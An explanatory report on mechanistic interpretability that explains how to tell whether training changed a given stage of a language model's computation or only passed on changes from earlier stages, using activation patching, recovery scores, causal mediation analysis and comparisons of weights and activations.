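# Finding which stage of a model's computation training changed

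## What is being asked, and the basic ideas needed

A language model computes its output in a series of steps, and training changes the weights, the numbers that determine what each step does. When a model behaves differently after training, we may want to know which step is responsible. This question is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computation inside a neural network produces its behavior, and more specifically of model diffing, the comparison of two models' internals. It is hard to answer because each step works on the results of earlier steps. If training changes an early step, later steps produce different results too, even those whose weights stayed the same.

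Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, ran into this problem when they gave language models a text that places objects in seven boxes (the apple is in Box F, the computer in Box Q, and so on) and had them complete the sentence "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, a general-purpose model from Meta, named the right object in 66% of 500 trials, where guessing would get 14%. Two versions of the same model with further training on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, got 82%, although their extra training data had nothing to do with boxes. Prakash and colleagues had worked out roughly how Llama-7B does the task. Some components gather information about the part of the text that mentions the box, others detect the position of the matching object, others carry that position to the end of the sentence, and a last group uses it to find the object and copy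 it out. The higher score could come from an improved copying step or from a more accurate position passed to an unchanged copying step. The copying components would put out better answers in both cases, so their output alone would not show which stage had changed.

### Why anyone needs to know

One reason to look for what training changed is auditing. Many of the behaviors that matter for safety appear during the training that follows a model's initial general training, and *Diff Mining* (2026), which introduces a method for comparing two models' output probabilities, gives this as a motive for studying a pair of models instead of one. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation of the updated model alone cannot show whether a feature arrived with the update or was already there. They also give a legal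 reason. As they read the EU AI Act and comparable American and Chinese rules, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must be able to document what changed.

Repair is another reason to locate the change. Training on harmless medical or legal text can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for measuring and undoing this side effect. Among the repairs it catalogues, those that edit weights directly range from adjusting the whole model to adjusting a single circuit, and narrower edits depend more on having located the safety behavior correctly. Restoring lost skills poses the same difficulty. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning made performance collapse on at least one benchmark. Moving all the weights back toward their old values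 restores what the model lost but also removes what it learned.

Merging combines the weights of several specialized models into one. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) describes a method that takes into account the importance of each layer, or of smaller modules within it, when combining a safety expert with a multilingual one. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored individual components by how much of a trained capability their weights carry. They used the scores to guide merging and got the best average performance across the combinations they tried.

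### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Each part adds its result to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Write x₀ for the vector a token starts with, a₁ and m₁ for what the attention part and the MLP of layer 1 add, and a₂ and m₂ for the same in layer 2. After two layers the stream at that token holds

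x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

The sum makes it easy to isolate what each component contributed, but later contributions depend on earlier ones. The first MLP computes m₁ from x₀ + a₁, the second attention component computes a₂ from x₀ + a₁ + m₁ (and from the streams at earlier tokens), and so on. A component is upstream of later components and downstream of earlier ones. Real models also rescale the stream before each component takes it as input, which Elhage and colleagues leave out of their equations.

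The attention part contains several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. A head moves information from one token position to another. It computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at the ninth token, for example, the head compares the query there with the key at each of the first nine positions, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, and a final matrix converts the average into what the head adds to the stream at the ninth token. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them are separable. Training can improve either one. A head may also attend to better positions without any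 change in its own parameters, because the stream from which it computes its query has improved.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (which in the original design turns negative numbers into zero), and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the literature to describe attention as mostly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as transforming that information and often retrieving facts. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

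### Kinds of training, and two uses of the word "stage"

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to score well on the second model's predictions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a second model to predict choices, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

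Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of doing any of these with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Goat-7B learned arithmetic this way, while FLoat-7B learned from the same data without LoRA. LoRA also makes it easier to compare a model before and after training, because any matrix that received no correction is certain to be unchanged.

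Papers use the word "stage" in two senses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares versions of the OLMo 3 model across "training stages", meaning successive steps of the training pipeline, while Sun and colleagues use the word for steps of the computation inside one model. This report uses "stage" for a step of the computation (a layer, a block of layers, or a group of components with one role) and "training phase" for a step of the pipeline. The base model is the checkpoint (saved copy) from before the training under study, and the trained model is the checkpoint from after it, with the same architecture. A base model may therefore have had earlier training. In the cases Seth and colleagues consider, it has already been through safety training, and the training under study is the later fine-tuning.

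The choice of the pair of models also limits what a comparison can show. The OLMo 3 branches in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* differed in both data and training objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training for reasoning, however carefully the change is located inside the model.

### Activation patching and the recovery score

An activation is any intermediate result in a model's computation, such as the output of one attention head or the state of the residual stream at one layer. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether the output changes to match. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two prompts. The experimenter first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum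 is in", where the answer should be Rome. In a third run, the experimenter uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output is now Paris, that activation carried information that matters for the answer.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, show a version in which the experimenter copies the whole stream at layer 20, at the token "Tower", into the Colosseum run. The answer changes from Rome to Paris. However, converting that layer-20 state directly into words gives "France" as the top candidate and "Paris" only third, so the later layers evidently still had processing to do. The patch also doesn't identify which component supplied the information, because the stream at layer 20 is the sum of everything that earlier components added, and copying it copies all their contributions at once.

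Zhang and Nanda put the effect on a scale by measuring the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" in each run, and dividing the change that the patch produced by the full difference between the two unpatched runs. A result of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the Eiffel Tower result completely. The same idea works for two models. Call any computation made partly from the base model and partly from the trained model a hybrid, and measure the behavior in all three:

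recovery = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on bad medical advice. Afterwards, 7.2% of its answers to test questions were misaligned, up from 0.0%. They then had the base model generate answers using the attention keys and values that the fine-tuned model had computed for the preceding text. This produced misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, a recovery of 4.8 / 7.2, or about 0.67 of the increase. Across three models and twelve tasks, habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred in the same way, whereas skills such as extracting data records mostly did not, and seemed to depend on using the fine-tuned weights to generate the answer. The experiment separates changes in how the model processes earlier tokens from changes in how it produces the next one, but it does not identify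 a specific layer, because the copied keys and values came from every layer.

Recovery can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With Llama-7B at 0.66 and Goat-7B at 0.82, a hybrid that scored 0.86 would have a recovery of 1.25, and one that scored 0.62 would have −0.25. Recovery also becomes meaningless when the gap between the two models' scores is small. Prakash and colleagues tested a third descendant of Llama-7B, the chat model Vicuna-7B, which scored 0.67. It got only five more trials right out of 500 than Llama-7B, so a hybrid that got five more right by luck would show full recovery. The choice of behavioral measure also matters. Zhang and Nanda found that a probability-based measure can miss components that hurt performance, while the logit difference can detect them.

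### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that training "changed layer 12" could be an answer to any of these:

- Which weights moved?
- Which activations differ between the two models?
- Which components matter for the behavior?
- Which components now treat the same input differently?

Subtracting one checkpoint from the other shows which weights changed, without running either model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), for example, describes an audit that looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in the weight changes alone. But the size of a change is not a reliable guide to its effect on the behavior of interest, because a large change in a matrix may act only on inputs that never occur in that behavior, and a small change may affect it strongly.

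Comparing activations means running both models on the same text. The differences at each component combine its own changes with those it inherited from upstream, and large differences don't reliably mark the components that matter. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on six datasets covering sentiment, translation and question answering. They measured how far each layer's attention patterns and internal states had shifted, and used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate which components the fine-tuned model relied on. The two measures were only weakly related. The internal states shifted most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. One would expect inherited differences to accumulate there, but the study was not designed to test that explanation.

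A component can be important for a behavior both before and after training without having changed. Prakash and colleagues identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that reproduce the model's full 66% on the box task when all other heads are neutralized. The same 72 heads score 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B. All three models therefore rely on much the same heads, although the two arithmetic-trained models also use others, for about 175 in all. A list of important heads doesn't show where the improvement came from. Sun and colleagues caution more generally that a component may look decisive in a patching experiment because it gathers signals from upstream, even though its own weights implement little of the capability.

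Finding the stage that training changed means answering the remaining question of which components now do something different with the same input. Call such a difference a local change. Barez and colleagues describe one method aimed at finding local changes, which learns a correction that makes the base model's MLPs reproduce the behavior of the trained model's MLPs. A local change may not matter for the behavior of interest, so a full answer also has to show that the change affects the output, usually by measuring recovery. In the box task, this would mean giving the copying heads of Llama-7B and those of Goat-7B the same stream as input, then checking whether their outputs still differ and whether the difference raises the score. The experimenter has to make the inputs match because, once any upstream stage has changed, the two sets of heads generally receive different inputs in ordinary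 runs, even when the text is identical.

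## How a change in an early stage appears in later ones

After training, a stage can produce a different output because its own weights changed or because it now receives different input from earlier stages. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) draws the same distinction with a credit score. If someone's score is much higher than it was a year ago, the bank may have switched to a new scoring model, which corresponds to a local change, or the person may have become wealthy, which corresponds to an inherited one.

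For a stage of a language model, write f for the function that the stage computes and h for the input it receives. Running the two models normally gives f_base(h_base) and f_trained(h_trained), and the difference between these mixes both causes. Separating them takes two more computations, both of them hybrids:

- f_trained(h_base) is what the trained stage does with the base model's input. Subtracting f_base(h_base) isolates the local change.
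- f_base(h_trained) is what the base stage does with the trained model's input. Subtracting f_base(h_base) isolates the inherited change.

Inherited changes are hard to avoid in a transformer, even in frozen layers, because all later layers take their input from the same residual stream. These changes may have a large or small effect on later outputs. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero whether its input is −1 or −3, but it passes on the full difference between two positive inputs.

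### A model with two stages

The smallest model that shows the problem has two stages, each of which multiplies by one number. The first stage multiplies the input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b:

output = b × a × input

Suppose the input is 1 and the base model has a = b = 1, so its output is 1. After training, the output is 3. Training may have raised only a to 3, or only b. These two trained models give identical outputs for every input, so no behavioral test can distinguish them. The second stage's output also rises from 1 to 3 in both.

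An experimenter can copy different things from the trained model into the base model and see what comes out:

| Copied into the base model | Output if only a changed | Output if only b changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Second stage's output | 3 (recovery 1) | 3 (recovery 1) |
| First stage's output | 3 (recovery 1) | 1 (recovery 0) |
| Second stage's weight b | 1 (recovery 0) | 3 (recovery 1) |

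Copying the second stage's output recovers everything in both columns, because that output, the number 3, already reflects every earlier step. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to activation patching in general, since a patch cannot show whether a component extracts something new or passes along what earlier components computed. Copying either the first stage's output or the weight b does distinguish the two possibilities. Copying b leaves the base model's first stage unchanged and alters only how the second stage uses the result.

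Suppose a model has 32 layers and training changed only layer 12. The experimenter copies the complete state after layer 1 from the trained model into the base model, then the state after layer 2, and so on, each time letting the base model's remaining layers finish the computation. Recovery is 0 through layer 11 because the two models' states are identical up to that point. It jumps to 1 at layer 12, where the change was made, and stays at 1 through layer 32 because every later state is computed from the changed one.

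### When both stages change

Training usually changes many layers at once. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a, a later layer multiplies the result by b, and training raises both a and b from 1 to 2. For an input of 1, the output rises from 1 to 4. Changing only a or only b gives 2, so each change alone adds 1, and together these account for 2 of the total rise of 3. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction, in which the doubled b multiplies an input that a has already doubled.

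How the change of 3 is divided between the stages depends on which one is replaced first. Replacing the first stage takes the output from 1 to 2, and then replacing the second takes it from 2 to 4, so the first stage gets 1 and the second gets 2. In the opposite order, the first stage gets 2 and the second gets 1. The training history can't be used to choose between these splits, because training adjusts both weights together over many small steps.

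Budhathoki and colleagues regard this dependence on order as arbitrary, and remove it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. One computes each cause's contribution under every possible order and takes the average. With two causes there are two orders, so the second stage's share is

½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (4 − 2) = 1.5

and the first stage's share is also 1.5. Budhathoki and colleagues ask two things of any such method: a cause that did not change must get nothing, and the shares must add up to the total change. Shapley values meet both requirements. But (1, 2) and (2, 1) meet them as well, so these requirements are no reason to prefer the average. What averaging adds is equal treatment of the two orders, and that is a convention too.

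To explain change in a system with several mechanisms, *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) replaces the mechanisms in a causal graph one at a time and averages over orders, which gives Shapley values. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still gives order dependence as the reason for averaging. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) also presents an alternative to Shapley values that follows the causal order. It measures each mechanism's contribution with everything upstream already changed and everything downstream not yet changed, which gives (1, 2) in the two-stage model. This alternative also takes much less computation. For a model with 32 layers, it needs 31 hybrids in addition to the two original models, whereas exact Shapley values need all 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample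 of combinations, as Budhathoki and colleagues do when there are more than 30 input variables.

Shapley shares also depend on what counts as one stage. If the first stage doubles its input and the second quadruples its own, so that the output goes from 1 to 8, their shares of the increase are 2.5 and 4.5. If we instead count the second stage as two stages that each double their input, as one might count a layer's attention and MLP separately, all three stages get an equal share of about 2.33. The first stage's share falls from 2.5 to 2.33, although both models are the same as before. For this reason, Sun and colleagues tell readers to interpret their localization of instruction following relative to the size of the units they swapped, which were single heads and neurons.

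Whether two layers interact also depends on the scale of measurement. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the rise from 1 to 4 becomes a rise from 0 to 2. Each doubling adds 1, so there is no interaction. If one study measured probabilities and another measured log-probabilities, they could therefore disagree about whether two layers interact, even if both studied the same pair of models.

On some measures, the interaction can be the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone. A model would behave like this if training taught an early layer to write a new signal and a later layer to use it. In the two-stage model, set a = b = 0 before training and a = b = 1 after. The output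 goes from 0 to 1, but replacing either stage alone leaves it at 0, so an experimenter who tests each stage separately finds no effect. One who replaces the second stage while keeping the first replacement in place credits the whole change to whichever stage was replaced last. The size of interactions in real language models has to be measured by experiment, and one way is to join the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other.

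### Training as a treatment

The same arithmetic arises in medical statistics, where causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect goes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, imagine a trial in which getting people to stop smoking reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks, and ask what fraction of the effect on heart attacks does not go through blood pressure.

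For a language model, training is the treatment, the upstream state is the mediator, and the behavior is the outcome. Write Y(d, u) for the output of a model with downstream weights d and upstream weights u, where each is either base or trained. With a = b = 2 after training, the four possible values are

- Y(base, base) = 1
- Y(trained, base) = 2
- Y(base, trained) = 2
- Y(trained, trained) = 4

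The definitions go back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl gave them a general form that also covers nonlinear systems. He called the effects "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had by itself, not one the experimenter sets.

The **natural direct effect** is Y(trained, base) − Y(base, base). The first term combines the trained model's downstream weights with the base model's upstream state, so the difference is the effect of the local change downstream, which equals 1 here. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through the upstream state.

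The **natural indirect effect** is Y(base, trained) − Y(base, base). In the first term, the base model's downstream weights process the trained model's upstream state. The difference is the effect of the inherited change, which is also 1.

The **mediated interaction** is whatever these two leave over:

Y(trained, trained) − Y(trained, base) − Y(base, trained) + Y(base, base) = 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1

Older analyses used only two terms, the direct and indirect effects, so they had to include the interaction in one of them. Robins and colleagues described both versions. Adding the interaction to the indirect effect gives 2 for upstream and 1 for downstream, while adding it to the direct effect gives 1 for upstream and 2 for downstream. These versions correspond to the two orders of replacement. Reporting the three terms separately avoids the choice, but it does not assign the interaction to either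 stage alone.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to gender bias in language models. Their treatment was an edit to the text. In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. When "man" replaced "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which they found surprising in a nonlinear model. This result comes from comparing two texts in one model, so it doesn't show that the effects of training add up in the same way.

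The two settings also differ in what the mediator must include. When training is the treatment, the mediator has to be the complete upstream state, which is the residual stream after the chosen layer at every token position. If the experimenter holds only one head's output at its base value, changes in other upstream components still reach the end of the model through the stream. The "direct effect" then combines local changes in downstream components with inherited changes that bypassed the head.

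### What experiments on models can and cannot settle

In medicine, the hybrid terms are hard to estimate. Y(trained, base) corresponds to a person who has stopped smoking but has the blood pressure they would have had if they had continued. Nobody can observe this outcome, because a person can't both stop and continue. Robins and Greenland showed that randomly assigning the exposure is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects. If the exposure and mediator interact, also randomly assigning a way to block the mediator's effects is still not enough. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that certain quantities from the two incompatible situations are statistically independent. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) gives an example in which this kind of assumption produces a wrong value for the direct effect,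 and no experiment on the variables involved could reveal the error.

None of this applies to a model whose weights are available. As Vig and colleagues point out, one can run the model on the same input under any intervention. All four values of Y(d, u) can be computed directly, with no hidden common causes to adjust for. The only remaining uncertainty is how well the chosen prompts represent the inputs of interest. For medicine, Robins and Richardson propose thinking of a treatment as several parts that one could in principle assign separately. Such parts can be hard to imagine for a medical treatment, but a trained model's weights already come in parts that can be assigned separately.

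The measured effect of a stage can depend on which model one starts from. All the natural effects above start from the base model, but one can also start from the trained model and put base weights back. Restoring b = 1 lowers the output from 4 to 2, and restoring a = 1 does the same. Inserting one trained stage into the base model therefore produces a third of the total change, while removing one from the trained model undoes two thirds of it. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect in one direction minus the direct effect in the opposite direction. Here that is 1 − (−2) = 3. When the effects of the two stages add, both directions give the same answer.

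Which direction to use depends on the purpose. The insertion result is useful for someone who wants to transfer a skill to the base model by copying one layer. The removal result shows how much of an unwanted behavior would disappear if one layer went back to its old weights. If either number is quoted as "the contribution of layer 12" without the direction, readers may use it for the wrong purpose.

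The reference state can also be one that neither model produces. Pearl's controlled direct effect holds the mediator, here the first stage's output, at a value m that the experimenter chooses. Changing b from 1 to 2 then raises the final output from m to 2m, so the effect is m. The effect is 1 at the base model's state and 2 at the trained model's. If the experimenter sets m to zero, the effect is 0 and the second stage appears unchanged.

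*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* restates a four-part decomposition by the epidemiologist VanderWeele that accounts for this. It adds a "reference interaction", the difference between the direct effect at the base model's own state and the direct effect at the chosen value m. With m = 0, the rise of 3 consists of a controlled direct effect of 0, a reference interaction of 1, an indirect effect of 1 and a mediated interaction of 1. With m = 1, the reference interaction is zero, which leaves the same three terms as before.

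### Effects along a single route

The two-stage model has only one route from the first stage to the output. In a transformer, an early component can affect the output directly through the residual stream, or indirectly by changing what later components add to it. Pearl's path-specific effects measure the effect along a chosen route.

Suppose an early component takes an input of 1 and outputs z = a × input, a later component copies this into w = z, and the final output is z + w. In the base model a = 1, so z and w are both 1 and the final output is 2. Training changes a to 3, so z and w are both 3 and the final output is 6. To measure how much of this rise of 4 passes through the later component, we can give that component the trained value z = 3 while using the base value z = 1 in the final sum. The output is then 1 + 3 = 4, so the route through the later component accounts for 2 of the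 rise and the direct route for the other 2.

The calculation requires z to be 3 for one recipient and 1 for the other. In Pearl's analysis, such an effect can be impossible to estimate from data on people, even without hidden common causes. But in a neural network, the experimenter stores both values and gives each recipient the appropriate one. Pearl describes this operation as changing which signals a mechanism receives, rather than fixing a variable's value for everything that depends on it.

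Route effects don't have to add up to the total either. If the final step multiplies z and w instead of adding them, the output rises from 1 to 9. Each route alone raises it by 2, so the other 4 of the 8 come from interaction. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* makes the same point about effects measured one at a time from the untreated state. It also defines effects that do sum to the total, by leaving each route switched on while measuring the next. The order of the routes then matters, just as the order of the stages did.

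### Changes that cancel

A harder ambiguity arises when two stages change in ways that undo each other. Suppose the base model's first stage outputs the vector (1, 0) and its second stage takes the first entry, so the final output is 1. Training rotates the vector by a quarter turn, to (0, 1), but the second stage now takes the second entry, so the final output is still 1. In matrix terms, the base model computes B × A × input and the trained model computes (B × R⁻¹) × (R × A) × input, where R is the rotation. R⁻¹ and R cancel, so the two models give the same output for every input.

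Training changed the weights of both stages and the state between them. The second stage meets the definition of a local change, because given the same vector (1, 0), it outputs 1 before training and 0 after. Yet the whole model still computes the same function. Both hybrids give 0, because in each the second stage takes the wrong entry. The direct effect is therefore −1, the indirect effect is −1 and the interaction is +2, for a total of zero.

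The results are more confusing when training brings a real improvement along with the rotation. Suppose the trained second stage also doubles the entry it takes, so that the trained model's output is 2. Both hybrids still give 0, and each has a recovery of (0 − 1) / (2 − 1) = −1. These values are negative mostly because the two halves of each hybrid use different internal formats, so they don't show that each stage's training made the model worse.

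Such cancellation can happen inside a single attention head. If training rotates the output of the matrix that computes the head's values and undoes the rotation in the head's final matrix, both matrices change but the head's behavior does not. Someone who compares the matrices one by one would count two changes, but testing the head as a unit would show none. Rotating the entire residual stream is much harder, because every component that takes input from it would have to adjust. Fine-tuning that changes the base model's weights only slightly seems unlikely to do that, though smaller or partial shifts are more plausible. Sun and colleagues rely on the stream as a common coordinate system, which is reasonable only to the extent that training left the stream's format unchanged.

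One could instead estimate the rotation by comparing the two models' states on many inputs, then apply it wherever a hybrid joins the two models. This would repair both hybrids in the example, but the correction must not be too flexible. In the model where training changed only a, from 1 to 3, a correction that can also rescale will divide the trained first stage's output by 3 to match the base model's. The hybrid with the trained first stage then outputs 1, so recovery is 0. In the opposite hybrid, the correction multiplies the base first stage's output by 3 before the trained second stage receives it, so recovery is 1. The experiment would then wrongly locate the change in the second stage.

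## Comparing weights and activations before and after training

The simplest way to compare a base model with its trained version is to compare their weights, or their activations on the same text, without modifying either model. A difference in a layer's weights means that training changed that layer, but its activations may differ only because earlier layers changed.

Training must have changed the first layer where the two models' activations differ, because that layer's inputs are identical in both models. This helps when training left the early layers unchanged. Full fine-tuning usually changes the first layer too, and then the rule can't show which later layers changed.

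### How far the weights moved

The usual measure of a weight change is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in a matrix's entries. If only two entries changed, by 0.3 and 0.4, the norm is 0.5. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines the norms of each layer's four attention matrices into one number. Its hypothesis is that the layers nearest the output change most.

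An absolute norm overstates changes in layers with large weights. A change of 1 is 10% of a matrix with norm 10, but only 1% of a matrix with norm 100. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) therefore divides each layer's change by the norm of its original weights. In a transformer pretrained on orbital trajectories, fine-tuning changed the first five blocks by less than 2% and the deeper ones by more than 10%. The paper cites this as evidence that fine-tuning overwrote the model's knowledge of physics. A norm can't show that, because it measures how much the weights changed, not how the change affects the way they process any input.

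The format in which weights are stored also affects where the change appears. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) breaks down the weight change in a model that combines attention with Mamba layers (another way of moving information between tokens) and blocks called shared experts. In a 16-bit version, the input matrices of the Mamba layers accounted for 52% of the squared change, the shared experts for 43% and attention for 6%, and more than half of the total was in the last third of the model. A second version stored the shared experts in 4 bits. The update was too small to move any of their weights to the next value that 4 bits can represent, so their share fell to zero and the Mamba matrices' share rose to 78%.

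Comparing weights only partly separates local change from inherited change. A layer whose weights are identical in both models has no local change, but a layer whose weights differ may still compute the same function, as in the attention head where one matrix rotates the values and the other rotates them back. Small weight changes, such as those DPO tends to make, can also have large effects on behavior.

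### How far the internal states moved

To compare activations at one layer, researchers run both models on the same inputs and make a table for each model, with one row per input and one column per entry of the internal state. They then subtract each column's average from its values. Two measures of the difference between the tables are common.

**Procrustes distance** scales both tables to the same overall size, rotates one to match the other as closely as possible, and measures the distance that remains. It runs from 0, when the tables match exactly after rotation, to √2 (about 1.41), when they are unrelated.

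**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** asks whether inputs that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other. For tables X and Y, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The result is 1 when the pattern of similarities is the same and 0 when the patterns are unrelated, so researchers often report 1 − CKA as the amount of change.

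Both measures ignore rotation and overall scale, which can hide a change that matters. In the two-stage model where training raised a from 1 to 3, every state after the first stage triples. Rescaling removes this difference, so both measures show no change even though the model's output has tripled.

### Change that grows toward the output

Studies of BERT, an early text model from Google, had reported that fine-tuning changes later layers more than earlier ones. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested this with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but the set also included Mamba and a recurrent network. For each run, Billa passed 290 short inputs through the model before and after training, measured the change at seven depths, and fitted a straight line to the seven values. A positive slope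 means the change tends to increase toward the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods and close to zero, at −0.03, in the other. It was also positive in all 12 standard runs on larger models, those with at least 1.3 billion parameters.

The slope can be positive even when the distance does not rise steadily. In one run on Pythia-160m, a small research model, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at 10% of the way through the network, 1.18 at 40%, and 0.57 at the last layer, but the slope was still 0.418. Later layers can apparently shrink a difference from earlier layers, as well as preserve or enlarge it.

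Billa froze the lower half of the layers in some runs, and the results show directly that activation measures pick up inherited change. When BERT-base trained further on its original task of filling in masked words, the distance at 40% depth was 0.113 with every layer trainable and 0.090 with the lower half frozen. A frozen layer has no local change, so the 0.090 must come from changes earlier in the model. The most likely source is the embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the first layer, though Billa does not give a cause. In the Pythia run above, freezing the lower half reduced the distance at that depth much more, from 1.18 to 0.03. Because freezing also affects how the rest of the model trains, these comparisons do not give the exact local and inherited shares of the original change.

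### What happens when every layer's weights move equally

Later layers might change more only because training gives them larger updates. To test this, Billa ran an equal-step control, rescaling the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights moved by 0.1% of their norm in the direction the optimizer had chosen.

Billa applied it to five transformers, some with sequential blocks and others with parallel blocks. In a sequential block, the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it, while in a parallel block attention and the MLP receive the same stream. Billa trained each model on four objectives. The model's original objective and span denoising (filling in missing stretches of text) both involve predicting words. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train the vectors that represent whole sentences. The table gives the Procrustes slope under standard training,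 then under equal steps.

| Model | Original objective | Span denoising | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (sequential) | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m (sequential) | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium (sequential) | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m (parallel) | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
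| CodeGen-350M (parallel) | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

In the sequential models, 10 of 12 slopes stayed positive, compared with three of eight in the parallel models, and one of those three was only 0.018. Among the four models that predict the next token (all except BERT), slopes also stayed positive more often for the word-prediction objectives (seven of eight) than for the sentence-vector objectives (two of eight).

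The difference between the designs reversed in larger models. When both were trained on next-token prediction for the same number of steps, the parallel model, Pythia-1.4B, had a steeper slope (0.265) than OPT-1.3B (0.099). Billa tested only two sizes of each, which is too few to establish a trend.

Equalizing the weight updates does not remove the change that each layer inherits from earlier layers, so a slope can remain. Suppose that each of 12 layers changes what it adds to the stream by a vector of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The two models' streams then differ by 1 after the first layer, by 2 after the fourth and by √12, or about 3.5, after the twelfth. The difference rises toward the output even though every layer changed by the same amount. Billa does not discuss this possibility, and interprets a slope that remains after equalizing as a sign of structure in the model's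 representations, beyond the size of the updates.

Accumulation does not have to produce a positive slope either. The residual stream usually grows with depth, and Procrustes distance measures change relative to the stream's size. Later layers can also respond to altered input in ways that reduce the difference. The slopes that remain therefore show that larger updates to later layers are not the only cause of the pattern, but they do not show how much of the rest is local.

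Some of the early change behind the negative slopes comes from the equal-step control. In models that predict the next token, the sentence-vector objectives send almost no training signal to the early layers, so those layers get tiny updates. The control enlarges these updates to full size, and as Billa explains, the early layers then move mostly at random.

Billa also found that in eight of nine models, slopes tended to be steeper when the new objective was further from the original one. This distance is the difference between the gradients that the two objectives produce at the last layer before any training.

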